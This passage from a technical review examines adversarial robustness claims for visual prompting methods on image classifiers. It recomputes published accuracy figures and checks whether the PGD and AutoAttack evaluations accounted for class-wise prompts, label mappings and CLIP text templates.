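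The random mapping has the higher adversarial accuracy in 14 of the 32 combinations of classifier and dataset. After conversion, it is ahead in only three, all on the house numbers of SVHN, and practically tied in one more. Neither mapping's SVHN scores are impressive, since always guessing the most common digit would be right for nearly a fifth of the test images.

### Merging old outputs

To recover some of the lost clean accuracy, Li and colleagues propose prompt boundary loosening. It merges the classifier's old outputs into groups before the label mapping is applied, and each group's score is the highest score among its members:

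I_i = max(V_i),

where V_i is the list of old scores in group i. Suppose a one-to-one mapping pairs "cat" with tabby and "dog" with wolf, and a picture of a cat scores 2 for tabby, 5 for Persian cat and 3 for wolf. The classifier answers "dog", because 3 is more than 2. If tabby and Persian cat share a group, the group scores 5 and the answer is "cat".

A setting T controls the merging. T is almost certainly the size of each group, although the paper's formulas make it the number of groups. *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists T = 3 for Flowers102, and three groups can't represent 102 kinds of flower. Groups of three would give about 333 groups. For textures and pets, it uses T = 15, which gives about 66.

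Merging doesn't make the outputs more sensitive. If an attack can change each old score by at most c, it can change the highest score in a group by at most c. But merging gives the attacker more targets, because raising any score in a wrong group can raise the group's score.

Merging helps fairly consistently, which is clearer after the conversion. Robust accuracy over all images rises in 60 of the 64 combinations of classifier, dataset and mapping, but the gains are small. One headline result is a 12.89-point rise in adversarial accuracy on DTD, for a ResNet-18 with a random mapping. Robust accuracy over all images rises there from 1.1% to 2.2%, which is about what guessing would give. With a ResNet-50 and an iterative mapping, the gains across the eight datasets range from 0.2 to 2.5 points.

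A linear layer appears to raise robust accuracy much more than merging does. Merging raised it from 7.6% to 8.8% for a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with an iterative mapping. Zhou and colleagues, who put a frame around the image and tested against a stronger attack, got 5.42% with an iterative mapping and 18.37% with a linear layer.

### Is adversarial training of the prompt still worth it?

Li and colleagues also trained prompts on attacked images for the robust ResNet-50, using an iterative mapping. This took about six times as long per epoch and about 1.5 times the computing resources. Each cell gives the percentage robust accuracy after conversion to cover all images, with Li and colleagues' percentage adversarial accuracy in brackets.

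| Dataset | Clean images | Attacked images | Clean images, merged outputs | Attacked images, merged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 6.1 (34.36) | 8.6 (53.27) | 7.8 (34.86) | 10.1 (52.43) |
| DTD | 7.9 (43.09) | 9.1 (51.68) | 10.4 (50.87) | 9.9 (51.23) |
| OxfordPets | 10.5 (38.53) | 9.2 (37.10) | 12.9 (38.15) | 12.0 (38.14) |

On Flowers102, adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy by 19 points, but only 2.5 more images per hundred survived the attack. On OxfordPets, it made both measures worse. Merging the outputs did better than adversarial training on textures and OxfordPets, with no extra training time. Li and colleagues call the burden of adversarial training intolerable, which seems fair for these three tasks.

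That conclusion seems to conflict with the jump from 35.20% to 54.15% for the robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The label mapping probably explains much of the difference. When Zhou and colleagues used an iterative mapping with the same robust ResNet-18, adversarial training changed robust accuracy from 20.01% to 20.85% with a frame, and lowered it from 17.77% to 13.78% with a whole-image pattern. Adversarial training helped more in some other cases with an iterative mapping, such as the robust XCiT-S12 on GTSRB, where it raised robust accuracy from 5.15% to 29.58% with a whole-image pattern. But with a linear layer, adversarial training improved on a clean-trained prompt in every test they ran on a robust classifier, so a defender who can train that layer has much more reason to use adversarial training.

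## How strong were the tests behind these figures?

Every robust accuracy figure is an upper limit, because a better attack might have succeeded where the tested one failed. True robust accuracy can be much lower than the reported figure if the attack ignored the prompt. Including a single prompt in the attacker's loss is simple, but there are more ways to make a mistake with class-wise prompts.

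### The attack that fits class-wise prompts

C-AVP scores each class under its own prompt and answers with the highest of those scores. An attack on an image of class y therefore succeeds when some wrong class k, scored under δ_k, overtakes y, scored under δ_y. An informed attacker should maximise

[ max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + η + δ_k) ] − f_y(x + η + δ_y), over all η with |η| ≤ ε.

A positive value means a wrong answer. Apart from the cut-off at −τ, this is the first of C-AVP's three extra losses, applied to an attacked image instead of a clean one.

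On CIFAR-10, each PGD step needs ten forward passes per image to find the highest-scoring wrong class, then the gradients of two scores. A 100-step attack on all 10,000 test images therefore takes about ten million forward passes, which is a modest amount of computation for a ResNet-18 on 32-pixel images.

The leading wrong class can change from step to step, so the attack may alternate between two targets. A more reliable version runs nine attacks, each with a fixed k, and counts the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. Chen and colleagues also call f_i a "prediction confidence", which suggests a probability. Probabilities very close to 0 or 1 barely change when the image changes slightly. The attacker can use their logarithms instead, which keeps the gradients useful without changing which class scores highest.

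An invented example shows why the choice of loss matters. Suppose an image of a cat has two pixel values, and the attacker can change each by up to 1 unit. Call the changes η₁ and η₂, and let the scores be:

- cat, under the cat prompt: 6 + η₁
- dog, under the cat prompt: 1 + η₂
- dog, under the dog prompt: 4 − 1.5η₂

An attacker who considers only the cat prompt lowers η₁ and raises η₂. An attacker who considers the selection rule lowers both.

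| Attack | Cat score, cat prompt | Dog score, dog prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | cat |
| Aimed at the cat prompt only | 5 | 2.5 | cat |
| Aimed at the selection rule | 5 | 5.5 | dog |

The first attack helps the defender because it raises the cat's lead under the rule from 2 to 2.5. More steps wouldn't help the attacker, who has already found the best η for the wrong loss.

### Which attack did C-AVP face?

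The paper by Chen and colleagues doesn't make clear whether the test attack took the prompt into account. It defines robust accuracy as the accuracy, after adding the prompt, on adversarial examples "against the victim model θ", where θ is the frozen classifier. Taken literally, this means the attacker targeted the classifier alone and the defender added the prompt afterwards. But the formula for the training attack includes the prompt in the loss, and the test may have used the same attack. If so, the test attack on C-AVP would have used the true class's prompt, as in the second row of the table. The experiment section gives only the attack budget and the number of PGD steps.

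The published numbers give mixed evidence about whether the attack included the prompt. A prompt trained on clean images left robust accuracy at 0%. If the attack had ignored the prompt, a strong pattern would probably have corrected at least a few images by chance, since blurring the image gave 25.92% in the test by Xu and colleagues. So either the attack included the prompt or the clean-trained prompt was very weak. A weak prompt is quite possible, because the network was already nearly perfect on clean images and had little to gain from one.

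On the other hand, C-AVP kept 62% of its correct answers when it tried every prompt in Xu and colleagues' AutoAttack test, which did target the bare network. It kept 60% in Chen and colleagues' own PGD-10 test. Similar figures are what one would expect if both tests had targeted the network without its prompts, though the similarity could easily be a coincidence. The paper links to its code, and the quickest way to find out is to check which loss the evaluation script maximises.

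Independent tests don't settle it either. Xu and colleagues probably ran their informed attack on C-AVP with the predicted-label rule. Huang and colleagues found that C-AVP classified texture images more accurately under PGD than when the images were clean. The cat example may explain this, because an attack on the true class's prompt can strengthen the right answer under the selection rule. I'd treat C-AVP's 33.63% under PGD-100 as a loose upper limit until somebody runs the informed attack on the full rule.

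### When the defence picks a prompt first

The rule that tries every prompt is fairly easy to attack, because its answer depends on ten scores that all change smoothly with the image. A rule that first picks a prompt from the bare network's predicted label is harder to attack with gradients. A small change to the image usually leaves the choice of prompt unchanged, so the gradient carries no information about how to alter that choice.

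An informed attacker can get around this by choosing the prompt in advance. For each class k, the attacker looks for an η that meets two conditions:

1. The bare network gives x + η the label k, so the defence picks δ_k.
2. With δ_k added, the network gives some class other than y the highest score.

Each condition has a margin, the amount by which the required class leads. The attacker can use PGD to maximise the smaller of the two margins, and the attack succeeds if both are positive for any k. This includes k = y, because an image can be classified correctly without a prompt and misclassified with one.

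In their AutoAttack test, Xu and colleagues attacked only the bare network, which meets the first condition but does not guarantee the second.

### Why more steps aren't enough

C-AVP's robust accuracy fell only from 34.75% with 10 PGD steps to 34.51% with 50 and 33.63% with 100. Even if accuracy had not fallen at all, that would only mean that the search had reached its limit for the loss and starting point it used.

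PGD can also stall with the right loss. Suppose the correct class's score is 2 higher than the wrong class's in a two-class task, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 12%. Multiplying both scores by 10 doesn't change the predicted class, but it widens the gap to 20 and cuts the wrong class's probability to about two in a billion. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability then rounds to 1, and part of the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Multiplying the original scores by 60 makes the whole gradient round to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so running more steps doesn't help.

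AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks to guard against failures like these. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the correct class's lead divided by a measure of how spread out the scores are, so multiplying all the scores by 60 has no effect. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

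AutoAttack still has to run on the complete defence, because running it on the bare classifier tests the classifier instead. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that when AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original image unchanged. If someone runs it on a robust bare classifier and passes the results to a defence, they are therefore testing the defence partly on clean images. This hardly matters for an ordinary ResNet-18, where the attack succeeds almost every time, but it would matter a lot for prompts on robust classifiers.

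### Tests on new tasks

The experiments by Zhou and colleagues are clearer on the main point, because their attacks run through the whole pipeline, including the prompt and the label mapping, in both training and testing. But their version of PGD starts from the clean image rather than a random point, which makes it more likely to get stuck if the gradient there is zero or misleading.

They report AutoAttack results for only one network, ViT-S+ConvStem with robust weights, using a whole-image prompt and a learned linear layer trained on attacked images. FGSM in the table is a single-step gradient attack, and the budget is ε = 4/255. All figures are percentages.

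| Dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 71.69 | 47.18 | 44.08 | 60.42 | 40.89 |
| OxfordPets | 83.04 | 54.36 | 49.33 | 70.81 | 48.42 |
| SUN397 | 67.17 | 38.50 | 26.03 | 55.95 | 30.02 |
| Food101 | 50.34 | 24.88 | 23.15 | 34.88 | 19.26 |

On flowers, pets and food, the AutoAttack figures are 0.9 to 3.9 points lower than the PGD-20 figures, which is reassuring. The Square column shows that Square, which doesn't use gradients, does much worse than PGD. That is also reassuring, because Square might do better than PGD if the gradients were misleading.

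The SUN397 row is odd because AutoAttack appears 4 points weaker than PGD-20. AutoAttack doesn't include a PGD-20 run, so it could fail on a few images where PGD-20 succeeds, but 4 points would be over 1,000 images if the test set is a quarter of SUN397, as Zhou and colleagues describe. A mismatch between runs seems more likely. The clean accuracy in this row varies by 3.49 points across repetitions, compared with 0.24 or less for the other datasets, and another table in the paper gives it as 67.71%. The PGD-20 figure is identical in both tables and varies by only 0.04 points, so it may come from a different set of runs than the rest of the row.

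Li, Li and colleagues tested clean-trained prompts with a single-step attack, so the single-step column is relevant to their study. On the three datasets without the anomaly, AutoAttack fools the classifier on 11% to 23% of the images it still classified correctly under FGSM. That share might be higher for a prompt trained without attacks.

For ordinary classifiers, all the evidence comes from PGD-20, and some results suggest that it missed successful attacks. An ordinary ResNet-18 with a clean-trained whole-image prompt and a linear layer had 8.48% robust accuracy on GTSRB traffic signs at ε = 4/255, and still had 6.66% when the attack budget doubled to 8/255. Nothing in that training encouraged robustness, and doubling the budget should have made the model misclassify most of the remaining images. The same setup on CIFAR-10 scored 0.40% and 0.25%. Likewise, the ordinary XCiT-S12 had 12.09%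 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after clean training, while every other combination of prompt and mapping for that network and task had 0.13% or less.

These exceptions all use a learned linear layer, whose scores can grow without limit. The rounding problem is therefore a plausible cause, though some traffic signs may just be distinctive enough to survive the attack. Running Square, or dividing the scores by a constant before the attack, would be an easy way to check.

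This matters for the best results on ordinary classifiers, such as the 44.39% for an adversarially trained prompt on XCiT-S12. If AutoAttack cut that figure in the same proportion as the Food101 figure above, it would fall to about 37%. If AutoAttack cut it as much as it cut C-AVP's figure on birds in Huang and colleagues' test, it would fall to about 14%, not far above the 10% floor. The first seems more likely to me, because the attack at least went through the whole defence, but nobody has published the test.

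Zhou and colleagues also varied the attack on a robust ResNet-18, using up to 100 steps and perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Robust accuracy fell as either increased, and the ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same. These results are useful for choosing among prompts on a robust classifier, but they don't show whether PGD was reliable on the ordinary classifiers.

### Attacks on CLIP

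CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text, so an attacker needs the defender's sentences as well as the visual prompt. To measure how much the sentences matter, Li, Guan and colleagues used six templates. Four were written by hand, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and two were made of random characters. They tested every combination of attack template and classification template, and averaged the results over 11 datasets.

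The attack using the defender's own template was the strongest in five of six cases and 0.06 points behind the strongest in the sixth. A mismatched template could make CLIP look more robust than it was. When the defender used "this is a photo of a", robust accuracy was 10.55% under the strongest attack but 13.81% when the attacker used a template of random letters.

That error of 3.26 points is larger than the average gain from adversarial visual prompts at ε = 4/255, which was at most 2.8 points. A mismatch between visual prompts changes the image rather than the text, so its effect could be larger or smaller. Even so, confirming a gain this small requires testing with an attack that includes the prompt.

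It isn't clear whether the attack used to test the visual-prompt baseline took the prompt into account. Li, Guan and colleagues say the attack used to train this baseline was independent of the visual prompt. They say the test attack uses the same sentences as the classifier, but their published attack procedure takes only an image, a label and text. They wrote that procedure for their own text-based method, so the code for the visual baseline may differ.

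The test attack starts from a random point and takes 100 steps of size ε/4. That is enough to cross the full allowed range of each pixel value more than 12 times, so the number of steps isn't the problem here.

The results with one training image per class are mildly reassuring. The visual prompt changed robust accuracy by half a point at most, so merely having a prompt didn't produce a large false gain. However, a prompt trained on so few images may have been too weak to disturb an attack. Yang and colleagues used the same experimental design, so their matching figures aren't an independent check. Repeating the PGD-100 test with the visual prompt inside the loss would settle whether the prompt falsely raised robust accuracy in either paper.

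### Other defences that act at test time

Chen and colleagues compare C-AVP with three defences that need extra computation for each image. Shi, Holtz and Mishne adjust the image to reduce a loss that needs no label. Yoon, Hwang and Lee clean the image with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. Chen, Li and Zhang use ideas from control theory to correct the signals inside the classifier as it runs.

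C-AVP takes 1.4 times as long as the bare network, while the control method takes 59 times as long and the generative model 176 times. The "42×" speed-up in the abstract is relative to the control method (59 divided by 1.4).

C-AVP's accuracy looks rather poor in the paper's own table. But Croce and colleagues had already re-tested all three rival defences with attacks designed for each one, and the last column gives their results.

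| Defence | Clean (%) | Robust, PGD-10, as listed by Chen and colleagues (%) | Robust, re-test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Holtz and Mishne | 85.9 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Yoon, Hwang and Lee | 91.1 | 40.3 | 33.7 |
| Chen, Li and Zhang | 56.1 | 50.6 | 5.6 (at ε = 2/255) |
| C-AVP | 57.6 | 34.3 | – |

The higher re-test figure for the first defence shows that the two robust columns come from different set-ups. Even so, the control method, which has the highest robust accuracy in Chen and colleagues' table, fell to 5.6% under a well-designed attack with only a quarter of C-AVP's budget. In the original figures, the defence apparently kept 90% of its correct answers under attack, which was a warning sign.

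After the re-test, only the generative model is a serious alternative to C-AVP. Its robust accuracy is about the same and its clean accuracy is 33 points higher, so it gives more correct answers for almost any mix of clean and attacked images. However, it takes about 126 times as much computing time. *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training and Purification Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that newer purifiers based on diffusion models do better still, but are slower, and that evaluations of their robustness are "much brittler".

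This comparison favours C-AVP, because its rivals have been tested against a tailored attack and it hasn't. Croce and colleagues found that none of the adaptive defences they studied significantly improved on a good fixed defence, and that some made the underlying classifier weaker. C-AVP differs somewhat from those defences because it doesn't optimise anything at test time. It is also easier to test properly, because there is no randomness to average over and no inner optimisation to differentiate through.

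### The scale set by adversarially trained weights

In 2022, one adversarially trained classifier that Croce and colleagues used for comparison had 63.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Such training can therefore do at least that well today. That classifier uses a stronger network than a ResNet-18, so the comparison is slightly unfair to C-AVP.

A fairer comparison for the same architecture is the 42.14% that Hou and colleagues list for ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. C-AVP scores at most 33.63%, under a weaker attack that may not have accounted for its prompts. An adversarially trained network also needs only one pass per image, compared with ten for C-AVP.
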